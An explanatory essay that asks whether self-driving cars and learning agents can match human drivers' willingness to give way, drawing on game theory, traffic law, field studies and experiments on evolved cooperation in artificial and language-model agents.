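# Can self-driving cars and other artificial agents match the prosocial dispositions and legal incentives of human drivers?

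## What is at stake when one driver gives way to another?

Giving way means letting another road user go first and losing some time as a result. Drivers do it at junctions, in merging lanes and at narrow places. The simplest case is when two cars travelling in opposite directions meet on a road wide enough for only one. Neither can go on until one of them pulls into a passing place or backs up to one. The driver who does this loses more time than the other, so each would prefer that the other give way.

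Human drivers usually settle who goes first in seconds, with a flash of the headlights or a raised hand. They may give way because they care about the stranger in the other car or expect the favour back some day, and custom and law also influence whose turn it is. Self-driving cars, which software controls without a human driver, now have to settle this with human drivers and with one another, and they sometimes fail. According to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, a video from November 2024 shows two driverless Waymo taxis stuck behind a delivery van, while a third, trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, has also stopped, with a fourth behind it. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that three Waymo cars blocked a residential street in the same city on 6 December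 2025. Two of them had touched while turning round, so this was more than a disagreement over who should go first. The trade site MotorBiscuit, in *3 Waymo Crash and Standoff Traps SF Neighborhood*, could only guess why none of them moved. Perhaps the way out meant reversing illegally up a one-way street, or perhaps the cars wait for an employee after any contact.

### The chicken game

In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, the standard model for the narrow road is the chicken game. Each of two players prefers that the other yield, and the worst outcome comes when neither does. The payoffs below follow Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, in which pairs of people steered small robot cars towards each other by remote control. A driver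 who goes straight through unhindered gains b. A driver who swerves off the road loses c in time and effort, which leaves b − c, and a collision leaves nothing. The figures in brackets are for b = 10 and c = 3.

| Your payoff | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 | b (10) |
| You swerve | b − c (7) | b − c (7) |

Suppose both drivers care only about their own payoff and neither can tell what the other will do. A driver does better to swerve if the other is certain to go straight (7 instead of 0), and to go straight if the other is certain to swerve (10 instead of 7). So two identical drivers cannot both settle on "always straight" or "always swerve", because each would gain by switching. The only stable strategy they can share is to mix the two. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, going straight gives an average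 payoff of 10 × (1 − p), while swerving always gives 7. These are equal when p is 0.3, or c/b in general, and if both drivers go straight with that probability, neither can do better by changing alone.

Selfish drivers therefore go straight 30% of the time. They collide in 9% of their meetings (0.3 × 0.3). In another 49% both swerve and neither uses the road, and exactly one gives way in only the remaining 42%. Each earns 7 on average, the same as if they always swerved, so their willingness to go straight gains them nothing. Drivers who take turns earn 10 at one meeting and 7 at the next, an average of 8.5.

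Zero is a mild payoff for a head-on crash. If the payoff is −990 instead, the same calculation shows drivers going straight only 0.3% of the time and colliding in nine meetings out of a million, but they still earn an average of 7 each. Fear of a crash makes them more careful, but it doesn't settle who should go first. With the crash payoff back at zero, suppose both drivers agreed to go straight less often than suits them, but still couldn't tell who would do it when. They could then earn at most about 7.2 each, by going straight 15% of the time. If both always yielded, they would earn 7 each again.

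Most of the gain, then, comes from the two drivers doing different things. If one driver always yields and the other never does, the total is 17 per meeting, the same as with turn-taking, though the same driver gets the smaller share every time. This is a problem for a fleet, meaning all the self-driving cars that run one company's software. When two of its cars meet at the narrow place, they use the same rule to choose, so they will make the same choice unless the rule depends on some difference between their situations.

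### Neighbouring games

In a social dilemma, each agent's best choice for itself leaves the group worse off than it could be. Chicken is one example. The prisoner's dilemma is harsher because each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Car weight is the usual road example. A heavy car protects its occupants whether other cars are heavy or light, but it endangers everyone else. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimate that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%. If all buyers choose heavy cars for protection, they lose much of the protection they paid for. White called this an arms race in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*. It is less certain how far buyers respond to one another's purchases, and Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings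 Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, call the evidence for such a feedback loop very limited.

The two situations need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate even when sure what the other will do, so getting cooperation requires changing the payoffs or what the player cares about. On the narrow road, a selfish driver already has reason to yield when sure that the other car will keep coming, so the drivers need a way to become sure who will yield without fighting over who gets the payoff of 10.

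Pure coordination is at the other end, where the players have no conflict. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out the game that the philosopher David Lewis made central to his 1969 account of convention. Two players each receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not, so left would do as well as right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the United States, where everyone drives on the right. Nobody gives anything up by conforming, so the habit largely sustains itself. In Chicken, both drivers also want to avoid a crash, but they are in conflict over which of them gives way.

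Giving way also affects other drivers, though in traffic models it helps them a good deal in some conditions and hardly at all in others. *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers* (Simão and Wardil, 2020) simulates a single-lane ring road on which some cars keep their place and others overtake whenever they safely can. At moderate densities, where free flow starts to turn into congestion, overtakers gain at the others' expense, but everyone travels more slowly if all drivers overtake than if none do. In the simplest version, which leaves out random braking, the paper's formulas give an average speed of 5 cells per time step when nobody overtakes and about 3.5 when everybody tries to, with one car to every six cells of road. Traffic slows because of the sudden braking when a car cuts back into the lane. The dilemma disappears in thin traffic, and with enough random braking overtaking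 can even raise the road's capacity. *Dilemma game in a traffic model with the crossing* (2010) shows a similar pattern at a junction without signals, where drivers who push across do better than those who stop, but total efficiency falls. This happens only when jammed and free-moving stretches exist side by side.

### What can move a driver to yield

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits others, whatever its motive, and it can have several causes. Altruism means benefiting another at a net loss to oneself, as when a driver in a queue stops to let a stranger's car out of a side road and will never see it again. Reciprocity means giving way to those who give way. Two neighbours who meet on the same lane every morning can take turns (direct reciprocity), and villagers may give way to a driver known for her courtesy even if she has never helped them (indirect reciprocity). Reciprocity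 need not leave a driver worse off in the long run, since neighbours who alternate get a payoff of 8.5, compared with 7 for selfish ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* treats norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, which social pressure keeps in place. This pressure comes from other people's approval and disapproval. If everyone on a lane expects the car nearer the passing place to back up, a driver who sits still can expect a honk and a glare. These are small sanctions, meaning costs that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm or a law.

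Law adds official rules and penalties, and the same meeting on a hill shows how close these rules can be to norms. Rule 155 of Britain's Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, advises drivers on single-track roads to reverse to a passing place if necessary and to "Give way to road users coming uphill whenever you can." For legal duties, the code instead uses MUST in capitals and cites the statute. California makes giving way a legal duty. Under *Vehicle Code section 21661*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the driver coming down a grade too narrow for two vehicles "shall yield" and, if necessary, back up. Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected penalty exceed its expected gain. In the example, a downhill driver who expects the other to swerve gains 3 by pushing on, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it must exceed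 3.

The slope rule also assigns the two drivers different roles, which goodwill cannot do, and both drivers can tell from the road which role is theirs. If both follow the rule, they never collide, and a driver who goes downhill as often as uphill earns an average of 8.5.

In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, as when a driver lets somebody in for the small satisfaction of it. Researchers who build learning agents use the term for a part of an agent's reward that comes from its design rather than from the task's payoff, such as a value placed on another's gain. If a designer gives a car 4 extra points whenever it lets another through, giving way to an oncoming car is then worth 11 points to it and driving through is worth 10. Waiting therefore has the higher reward, but two cars built this way still need a way to settle which of them goes.

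### How a machine comes by its manners

A learning agent works out how to drive by trial and error, much of it in simulation. Engineers first write a reward function, which calculates the score they train the agent to increase. It might add points for progress towards the destination, subtract some for harsh braking and subtract many more for a crash. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, usually a neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a decision to steer, brake or accelerate. At first the decisions are close to random. After each stretch of driving, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make actions that led to higher scores more likely, and it repeats this a huge number of times.

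That procedure favours the other driver only if what happens to him counts in the score, either directly or because his reactions affect it. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) note in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* that self-interested learning agents in social dilemmas typically settle into selfish strategies and fail to reach the outcome that is best for the group. Their own agents receive a reward that adds the points from the game to an intrinsic part that depends on how the other players are faring, and training adjusts the policy to increase this total.

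Wang and colleagues also separate the agent, which acts according to a policy, from the learner, which changes the policy's parameters. A car on a public road is normally an agent without a learner. Its policy stays fixed between software updates, and it receives no rewards as it drives, because the reward function was applied during training. A person who gets an angry horn at one bend can behave differently at the next, but the car follows the same policy until the company changes the software, and then every car in the fleet may change overnight. After the December standoff, Waymo told reporters that "we are able to learn from them" (KTVU, *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*), where "we" meant the company. Engineers also write some driving rules by hand, so an update can change how a car behaves toward other drivers without any training.

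### What "matching" human drivers could mean

A machine might match human drivers in behavior, by yielding where they do, about as often, and early enough for others to see what it is doing. Recordings of real encounters are the right evidence, as long as self-driving cars are compared with human drivers at similar places in similar traffic. An equal overall rate of yielding would not be enough, because a car could reach it by stopping for everyone on quiet streets and for no one in heavy traffic.

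Artificial agents could also match human drivers in the social result, however they achieve it. An average of 8.5 counts the same whether it comes from neighbourly habit, the rule about slopes or a radio message that assigns turns. The relevant measures are then delay, collisions and how the burdens fall on everyone present, including human drivers, and the evidence comes from simulations, experiments and traffic records. Results and dispositions can diverge, since Shirado and colleagues' participants earned more once an automatic system steered them clear of each other, although they had stopped taking turns.

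The most demanding kind of match is in motive, where the car yields because it gives some weight to the other driver's gain, as a considerate person does. Watching the car at the passing place cannot establish this, because a car that yields out of something like concern makes the same manoeuvre as one that yields to avoid a penalty. Researchers can at least ask people about their motives. *Reward-Mediated Individual and Altruistic Behavior* (2020) measured altruism through players' actions and scores, and separately through the players' own accounts of their motives, on a scale from self-oriented to others-oriented. A driving policy cannot give such an account, but its makers can inspect the reward function they trained it on, which nobody can do with a human driver. They can also run the car in simulation without the penalties and returned favours to see whether it still gives way. Neither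 check is conclusive, because a reward function records what the training encouraged, and a network can learn to score well on it for reasons its designers did not have in mind.

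## Why do human drivers give way?

Even a selfish driver yields to a car that is sure to keep coming. It is harder to explain why a driver who could have pushed through lets the other car go. She gives up 3 in the payoffs of the chicken game, and on a busy road she mostly does so for strangers she will never see again. If there is a one in a hundred chance that such a stranger ever does the same for her, her expected return is 0.03. Her reputation also gains little, because most of the people who see the courtesy don't know who she is.

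Repayment and reputation should therefore have little influence between strangers. The remaining possible reasons for giving way are concern for the other person, shared norms and the law. These are hard to tell apart on the road because at a yield sign all three are reasons to give way.

### How often drivers yield, and to whom

*Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings* (2007) reports six hours of observation of drivers and cyclists at each of 25 cycle crossings in Swedish cities, some at intersections or roundabouts and others between junctions. In the preliminary results, 30% of drivers did not yield to cyclists even where signs and markings before the crossing required it. Fewer drivers yielded where motor traffic was faster. Fast drivers lose more time by braking, but they also have less time to notice a bicycle, so we cannot tell from these counts whether drivers were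 unwilling to yield or did not notice the cyclist.

The figure also doesn't show why the other 70% stopped. They may have been obeying the sign, looking after the cyclist, or avoiding the trouble of a collision. It is a poor guide to how often two cars yield to each other, because a cyclist is more vulnerable than another driver and a driver who presses on can usually count on her to brake.

The thesis *Driver Interaction* reports a survey in which 1,276 Swedish drivers aged 18 to 74 said how often they would yield to another driver in ten imagined crossings. Each question stated that neither road was a major road, so the law required drivers to yield to a car coming from the right. Their answers depended on which side the other car came from, but also on how wide the roads were and what the other driver was doing, neither of which matters under the right-hand rule.

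These are informal traffic rules, behaviours that have become common at a particular kind of place and that supplement or contradict the official rule. Road width can determine who waits, as slope does on a hill, if everyone expects the driver on the narrower road to stop. Conflicts between formal and informal rules cause trouble. A driver coming out of a narrow street on the right has legal priority, but the driver on the wide road may assume she will stop.

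Drivers also differed in how they yielded. Some said they rarely yielded, and some said they always did. Others followed the right-hand rule most of the time, and the rest varied from one intersection to the next. An average rate of yielding would describe none of these groups, so it is a questionable target for a machine. The mixture also makes it harder for drivers to coordinate. If half of them always yielded and half never did, regardless of what the other driver did, two drivers who met at random would both push on a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. The other driver's speed and position presumably matter so much in the survey because people use them to guess what sort of driver they have met.

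The thesis includes a small field study of intersections and roundabouts, partly to check drivers' reports of their own behavior, which may be too favorable. It concludes overall that drivers rely on informal rules as well as formal ones. Observers in Belgium likewise saw more drivers break the priority rule at an intersection with priority to the right than at one where a single road had priority. Priority to the right requires drivers to remember the rule and work out how it applies, whereas a sign usually shows them when a single road has priority.

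### Waves, horns and disapproval

Drivers often raise a hand to thank someone who lets them in. *Sharing social space with strangers*, an analysis of ten Australian focus groups on driving etiquette, found that participants described courtesy as a mutual responsibility and expected more of it in some traffic situations than in others. They also valued "giving the wave", which acknowledges the favour and treats the encounter as a social one.

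The wave helps explain why drivers give way to strangers. It rewards the courteous driver immediately, so she does not have to meet the same person again to get something back. It also confirms her belief that the other driver shared her idea of good manners. The focus groups suggest that such exchanges can strengthen or weaken a driver's sense of what etiquette requires, but focus groups cannot establish how often people wave, or whether a driver who has just received a wave is more likely to let in the next car.

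The same informal rules can also lead to aggression when somebody breaks them. In *Driver irritation and aggressive behaviour*, 98 Swedish drivers filled in a questionnaire about what angers them on the road. Their answers fell into three categories: other people impeding their progress, reckless driving and direct hostility. In each category, drivers who reported more irritation also reported more frequent aggressive acts. Women tended to be more irritated than men, but men tended to act aggressively more often. The sample is small, the data are self-reported, and the link between irritation and aggression is only a correlation.

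Other drivers' disapproval can encourage a driver to give way, but it can also pressure her to keep moving. A driver who stops to let a car out of a side road holds up everybody behind her. If one of them honks in irritation, he punishes her for being courteous, and she may be less willing to stop next time. This is a problem for any theory in which honking keeps drivers considerate.

Drivers also do not disapprove equally of all illegal behavior. In a survey for *The behaviors that make us see red in traffic*, by the Swedish car seller Kvdbil, 68% of participants admitted to exceeding the speed limit at times, and only 15% counted speeding among the worst examples of bad road etiquette. Aggressive driving, described in the survey as driving that takes no account of others, annoyed 55%, yet 21% admitted to honking and gesturing at other drivers. Participants minded inconsiderate drivers more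 than speeding ones, although speeding drivers may well be more dangerous.

### Diplomats who did not have to pay

Norms and penalties operate together on most streets, so it is hard to say what drivers would do without the penalties. New York was an exception until late 2002, because diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in the city ignore their parking fines. Officers still wrote tickets, and *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used them to compare officials from 149 countries, most of whom worked within a mile of the UN complex and faced the same shortage of parking.

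Diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002, and owed over $18 million in fines. Many of these offences caused problems for other people. The most common, at 43%, was stopping in a loading zone where standing was forbidden, which typically meant blocking a driveway or business entrance. Another 7% were for parking in front of a fire hydrant.

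Diplomats from every country could park wherever they liked without penalty, but they behaved very differently from one another, so penalties can't be the only thing that restrains people. Kuwait's mission had about 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year and Egypt's about 141, while Norway, Sweden and Canada had none. Fisman and Miguel compared these counts with a survey-based index of corruption in each home country, using a statistical model that adjusts for mission size. In the model, each extra point of corruption multiplies the number of tickets by about 1.6. Nigeria and Norway were 3.36 points apart, so the model predicts about 80% fewer tickets for a country with Norway's score than for one with Nigeria's.

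The 80% estimate is imprecise, since the underlying coefficient (0.48, with a standard error of 0.18) is compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 35% to 94%. The raw correlation between the index and tickets per diplomat was also weak, at about 0.18. Kuwait, which had the worst record, scored as less corrupt than average, and Colombia had no unpaid tickets although it scored as more corrupt than average. Still, the relationship held up under several checks. Adjusting for national income made little difference, which counts against the idea that rich countries simply bought more parking spaces. A similar pattern appeared in violations late at night and well away from the UN, few of which can have involved parking for work.

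Goodwill towards the hosts may also have mattered. Countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many violations as the model would otherwise predict, and Fisman and Miguel suggest that the ties created by aid made diplomats less inclined to abuse their privileges. But these countries also had more to lose by annoying the United States, so their lower number of violations may not reflect concern for New Yorkers.

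In October 2002 the State Department allowed the city to revoke the diplomatic plates of vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets. Violations fell by more than 98%, and the average diplomat went from 0.9 unpaid tickets a month to 0.02. Diplomats from more corrupt countries still tended to have more violations than other diplomats, by about the same proportion as before.

Diplomats committed unpaid parking violations more often the longer they had been in New York. The rate rose fastest in proportion among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started with very few violations, and almost all of their increase came before the city could revoke plates. Fisman and Miguel interpret this as partial convergence on a local norm of ignoring the rules. The evidence for the difference between countries is weaker than for the general rise, because the difference was no longer statistically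 significant when they compared each diplomat only with his or her own earlier record.

Some diplomats may also have feared embarrassment or punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, mostly on the general problem and the 2002 crackdown. A former city official told them that missions rarely if ever punished their staff for tickets. These findings make that explanation less likely but do not rule it out, so good behaviour may partly reflect what people at home would tolerate, as well as the diplomats' own values.

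Unlike a driver deciding whether to give way, someone who blocks a driveway has usually left before the victim arrives, so there is no wave, glare or risk of a crash to encourage consideration. Taking away plates was also an unusually effective sanction for illegal parking, because a parked car stays in place long enough for an officer to ticket it and the tickets accumulate on file, whereas a driver who barges through a narrow gap is out of sight in seconds. The diplomats' behaviour is good evidence that some people restrain themselves without legal penalties and that a credible penalty can restrain nearly everyone else. It doesn't show how much more often drivers would yield if the police enforced the duty to give way.

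### Oregon with fewer troopers

Research on ordinary drivers cannot easily show whether policing prevents deaths, because a state with dangerous roads may hire more police. More police would then go with more deaths even if each officer saved lives. *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* (DeAngelo and Hansen, 2014) avoids this problem by studying Oregon, which laid off 35% of its roadway troopers in February 2003 solely because of budget cuts. The number of citations then dropped dramatically.

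Injuries and deaths on the roads then increased significantly. DeAngelo and Hansen compared Oregon with control groups to estimate what would have happened there without the layoffs. They chose some control groups by geography and others by statistical methods, and the results were similar. They estimate that about $309,000 of spending on state police prevents one highway death, according to the American Economic Association's *More spending on traffic enforcement could prevent road deaths* (2017).

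Oregon's drivers still had private reasons to avoid a crash after the trooper layoffs, and the layoffs did not change their manners. Injuries and deaths rose anyway, which suggests that fear of harm and ordinary courtesy did not fully make up for the missing patrols. But a highway death need not involve a failure to yield. Someone who drives faster because there are fewer troopers about can kill somebody without refusing anyone priority. Troopers may also save lives by taking drunk drivers off the road or by reaching a crash early, neither of which depends on other drivers fearing a fine. In the Swedish field study, fewer drivers gave way to cyclists where traffic was faster, so speed is the likeliest link between patrols and yielding, but the Oregon results do not test it.

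### Obeying a rule that nobody is enforcing

When two drivers meet at a narrow place, there are usually no police in sight, and the chance of a fine for failing to give way must usually be tiny. If traffic law affects what drivers do there, it must do so by some means other than the threat of a fine, and social scientists have proposed two.

One explanation is that people obey the law when they believe that it and the officials who apply it have legitimate authority over them. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) cites Tyler (1990) for the finding that police who treat people with respect and dignity gain legitimacy, which makes people more likely to cooperate and comply. It also cites similar evidence about tax authorities. A driver who sees traffic law as legitimate will wait at a yield sign at midnight even when she could safely force the other car to stop.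 She is disposed to obey rules in general, but that disposition should weaken if she comes to think the police are unfair.

The other account concerns what drivers expect of each other. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) bases it on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, which is an outcome that stands out from the alternatives, so that each person expects the other to choose it. When two people try to give the same answer without talking, they tend to say "one" if asked for a whole number and "noon" if asked for a time of day to meet. These answers are better than others only because both people can guess them.

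Schelling saw that this also works when the two people want different things. McAdams uses Schelling's example of a traffic jam at an intersection, where a bystander steps into the road, holds up a palm to one car and waves the other on. The driver facing the palm would rather go first, but she expects the other driver to move because he has probably seen the signal too, so she does better to wait. The bystander has no official authority and cannot fine her. His gesture works because both drivers have seen it and each knows that the other has.

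A priority rule can create the same expectation without anyone standing in the road. McAdams argues that law is well placed to create such expectations because governments publicise their rules, for example on road signs, and because an official rule stands out from the many other things people say about how to behave. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, he told an audience that a one-way sign is something "we could imagine working without sanctions or legitimacy".

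The idea is difficult to test on real roads, because a yield sign combines information about who will go with the threat of a fine and the authority of the state. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) therefore left the law out. Participants played a version of chicken for money, with a new anonymous partner each round, so nobody could build a reputation or return a favour. A player who was aggressive towards a yielding partner won $2 and the partner got nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both were aggressive, each lost $1. Selfish players who cannot coordinate should be aggressive half the time, which earns them an average of 50 cents a round.

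In one condition the experimenter spun a spinner before each round. It pointed at random to one of the two outcomes in which one player is aggressive and the other yields, and players were told they could ignore it. Players who always followed it would average $1 a round, but in each round it gave one of them the role that paid nothing, and that player had a motive to disregard it. Players still tended to end up with the outcome it picked. A recommendation from another participant also worked, but it was significantly more effective than the spinner only when that participant had become leader on merit. So a signal with no authority can settle which of two strangers yields, and even a little legitimacy seems to make it more effective.

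In 2008, McAdams and Nadler tested the effect of legal rules in realistic disputes, holding sanctions and legitimacy constant. A legal rule about a property dispute made people more willing to comply only when the two sides also had something to gain by coordinating. This fits the theory, since a focal point should not help people whose interests are wholly opposed. It also suggests that the effect should be strong for narrow roads and merging lanes and weak for diplomats' parking, where an offender has little need to know what anyone else will do. However, the participants were saying what they would do in a described situation, not actually driving.

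McAdams and Nadler think that the focal effect supplements sanctions and legitimacy, which usually matter more. Nadler (2017) contrasts McAdams with the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who argues that when law affects behaviour, its coercive power is almost always part of the reason. Nadler thinks that law can work expressively, but mainly by shaping the values and norms of groups, which then influence individual members.

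Reviewing McAdams's later book on the subject, Gulati pointed out that stop and yield signs are much the same around the world but do not work equally well everywhere. He was writing from his hometown in India, where traffic was chaotic and most drivers did not seem to understand a stop sign. This is awkward for the focal account, because a sign that worked merely by standing out should work as well there as in Chicago. McAdams could fairly reply that a sign coordinates drivers only if each expects the other to heed it, and that in some towns nobody has grounds to expect that. But then a new sign depends on habits of compliance that something else has to create.

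Giving way also depends on knowing the rules, and not only in towns with chaotic traffic. In a poll of 1,316 Swedes for Kvdbil's *Only six out of ten know that you can get a fine*, 24% did not know that pedestrians have priority at crosswalks. If that ignorance is evenly spread, a driver and a pedestrian who meet at a crosswalk both know the rule only about 58% of the time, and neither can tell by looking whether the other does. In the same poll, 26% did not know that it is an offence not to yield to a car from the right where no other priority rule is posted. Some of them may still yield out of habit or courtesy, but they cannot be doing so for fear of a fine.

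## Can selection produce altruism in artificial agents?

Some drivers give way out of concern for a stranger, and it is puzzling that such concern evolved. Natural selection favors inherited traits that help their carriers leave more offspring, so a trait that helps others but leaves its carrier with fewer offspring should become rarer. Biologists have worked out the conditions under which such a trait can spread. These conditions matter for machines because engineers can run selection on a computer by scoring a population of agents, discarding the worst and replacing them with slightly altered copies of the best.

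Selection can eliminate altruism even when everyone would gain from it. Suppose a driver who lets a car out of a side road loses 3 seconds and saves the other driver 8. In a town where half the drivers do this, a driver waiting at a side road gets help half the time and saves 4 seconds on average. Courteous drivers lose 3 seconds when it is their turn to help, so they gain only 1 second overall, while the others gain 4. If people copied the habits of those who got home soonest, courtesy would die out. Nobody would then gain anything, though each driver would gain 5 seconds if everyone helped. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows that this is the general pattern when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The model covers traits that spread through culture as well as through genes.

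### Five rules

Altruism can spread if some mechanism gives helpers more than their share of the help. Nowak describes five such mechanisms and gives a condition for each in terms of the helper's loss, c, and the recipient's gain, b.

| Mechanism | Condition | When a driver loses 3 seconds to save another 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b, where r is relatedness | Relatedness must exceed 3/8, so a sister (1/2) qualifies and a cousin (1/8) does not |
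| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b, where w is the chance that the same two meet again | The chance must exceed 3/8 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing the other's reputation | The chance must exceed 3/8 |
| Network reciprocity | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | Drivers must have fewer than 2.7 neighbours each |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups | With ten groups, none can have more than 16 members |

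Hamilton's rule gives the condition for kin selection. A gene that makes its carrier help relatives can help copies of itself, because relatives may carry it too. Relatedness is the probability of sharing a gene. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had this in mind when he said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the example of sterile worker ants, which pass on shared genes by helping their relative, the queen.

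Direct reciprocity can favor helping between unrelated players. In Nowak's model, both players can help at every meeting. Players who use tit-for-tat help at the first meeting and then copy what the other player did last time, so two of them each gain b − c at every meeting. If w is the chance of another meeting, they have 1/(1 − w) meetings on average. A player who never helps gets b from a tit-for-tat player once and nothing afterwards. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat therefore does better than never helping when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

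In the side-road example, the chance that the two drivers meet again and the favour can be returned must exceed 3/8. Neighbours who share a lane easily meet this condition. In a large city the chance might be one in a hundred, and then a 3-second courtesy is worthwhile only if it saves the other driver more than 300 seconds. Tit-for-tat also works badly when drivers make mistakes. If one driver fails to stop because the sun is in her eyes, the other refuses next time, and the two may keep retaliating for a long while. Nowak describes a more generous version in which a driver still helps after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, or 5/8 in this example.

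Indirect reciprocity works poorly among strangers, who rarely know one another's reputations. Network reciprocity works when individuals interact with so few others that helpers can form clusters and mostly help one another, but a city driver interacts with hundreds of people. In group selection, selfish members increase their share of every mixed group, but groups of helpers grow faster, split more often and replace the other groups.

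None of these conditions seems to hold between strangers in city traffic. If selection shaped the kindness drivers show there, it presumably did so in small communities, where people met repeatedly and knew how their neighbours behaved.

The rules concern an act of help, such as letting a car out, whereas meeting on the narrow road is a game of chicken. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* applies the rules to other games and finds that direct reciprocity can turn chicken into a game with no dilemma. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, add that all five mechanisms can change the type of game, and that both kinds of reciprocity do so by weakening the temptation to exploit a partner. Drivers on the narrow road would still need something like the slope rule to settle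 who goes first.

### Evolving a reward for other players' gains

Wang and colleagues tried to produce altruism by selection in two simulated games. Five players at a time move around a grid and get a point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, waste builds up in a water supply and slows the growth of apples until none grow. A player can clear the waste, but must leave the apple field to do so and gets no points for it. Each round starts with the water too dirty for apples, so nobody scores unless somebody cleans. In Harvest, apples regrow faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each player gains by picking quickly, but when everyone does, the group collects less in the long run.

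The agents change on two timescales. The faster one is learning, as each agent's policy adapts to its total reward over many rounds of 1,000 steps. A small neural network calculates the intrinsic part of this reward from the points each of the five players has recently won, with older points counting less. Its middle layer has only two units, so it can do little more than set how much reward to add or subtract when others do well or badly.

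Evolution happens on the slow timescale. The training program draws the five players from a population of 50 agents, keeps a running average of their scores, and replaces the reward networks of low scorers with slightly altered copies of higher scorers' networks. Fitness, the score that decides which networks survive, counts only points in the game. The intrinsic reward can change what an agent learns to do, but producing a lot of it gives a network no direct advantage in selection.

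Agents without a reward network earned nothing in Cleanup and about 400 points per round as a group in Harvest, which is what five players get by grabbing apples as fast as they can. Wang and colleagues then gave each agent its own reward network and grouped agents at random. This made no difference in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest, because selection can remove a network that rewards its agent for other players' apples. Such an agent may learn to clean while the other four eat. Its score then falls behind theirs, and a copy of a more selfish network replaces its own.

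Scores were very high when Wang and colleagues instead ranked the agents by recent cooperation and grouped those with similar ranks. In Cleanup they measured cooperation by the time an agent spent cleaning, so cleaners shared their apples mainly with other cleaners. The same grouping did not help when the agents had no reward networks. It seems to have protected generous motives from exploitation but not created them. It also requires an accurate measure of each agent's cooperation, which the experimenters could take from their own records. A driver usually has no such record of the car in front.

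The agents did equally well in random groups if all five players in a round used the same reward network and networks were selected by the group's total score. Each player kept its own policy, which still competed on that player's own points. In Hamilton's terms, the players were clones in the part of their design that makes them generous, so a generous network could not lose to a selfish one in the same round. A network that led some player to clean raised the group's total and left more copies.

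Wang and colleagues also argue that evolved motives help because trial-and-error learning is poor at connecting an act to damage that comes much later, such as the damage from neglecting the water or stripping a patch. A reward for other players' recent success gives the agent an immediate reason to clean, and evolution can tune this reward because it compares results over many whole rounds.

Different reward networks evolved for the two games. In Cleanup, a simple bonus for other players' gains was enough. In Harvest, the network had two large weights of opposite sign. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the network also had to respond when other players took too many apples.

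The paper acknowledges an important limit: every agent had perfect knowledge of the others' rewards. A car can estimate how long another car has been waiting, but it cannot tell whether the driver is late for a hospital appointment or in no hurry. The quality of this information probably matters a great deal. The agents generally did worse, and their training was less stable, when the reward networks used estimates of what players would soon earn instead of records of what they had just earned.

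### Selection among language-model agents

Researchers can turn a large language model, a neural network that produces text, into an agent by describing a game to it and asking for its move. In most of these experiments, selection acts on written strategies or instructions and leaves the network unchanged.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 LLM agents play a game that resembles letting strangers out of a side road. In each round a donor could give up some of its units, and its partner received twice as many. No two agents met more than once, which ruled out direct reciprocity. But the donor could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, and how generous that partner's own partner had been before that, going back at most three rounds. Because recipients gain twice what donors give up, indirect reciprocity can sustain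 giving under Nowak's rule if donors know their partners' reputations more than half the time. After 12 rounds the richer half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

Over ten generations, agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those that used Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those that used GPT-4o gave less and less. Even the Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation donated an average of 50% or more of their units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are only weak evidence of one. These models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current models from their ranking.

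Selection may not explain all of the change. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents gave less. If a model tends to write more generous strategies each time it revises them, later generations will give more even if survivors are chosen at random.

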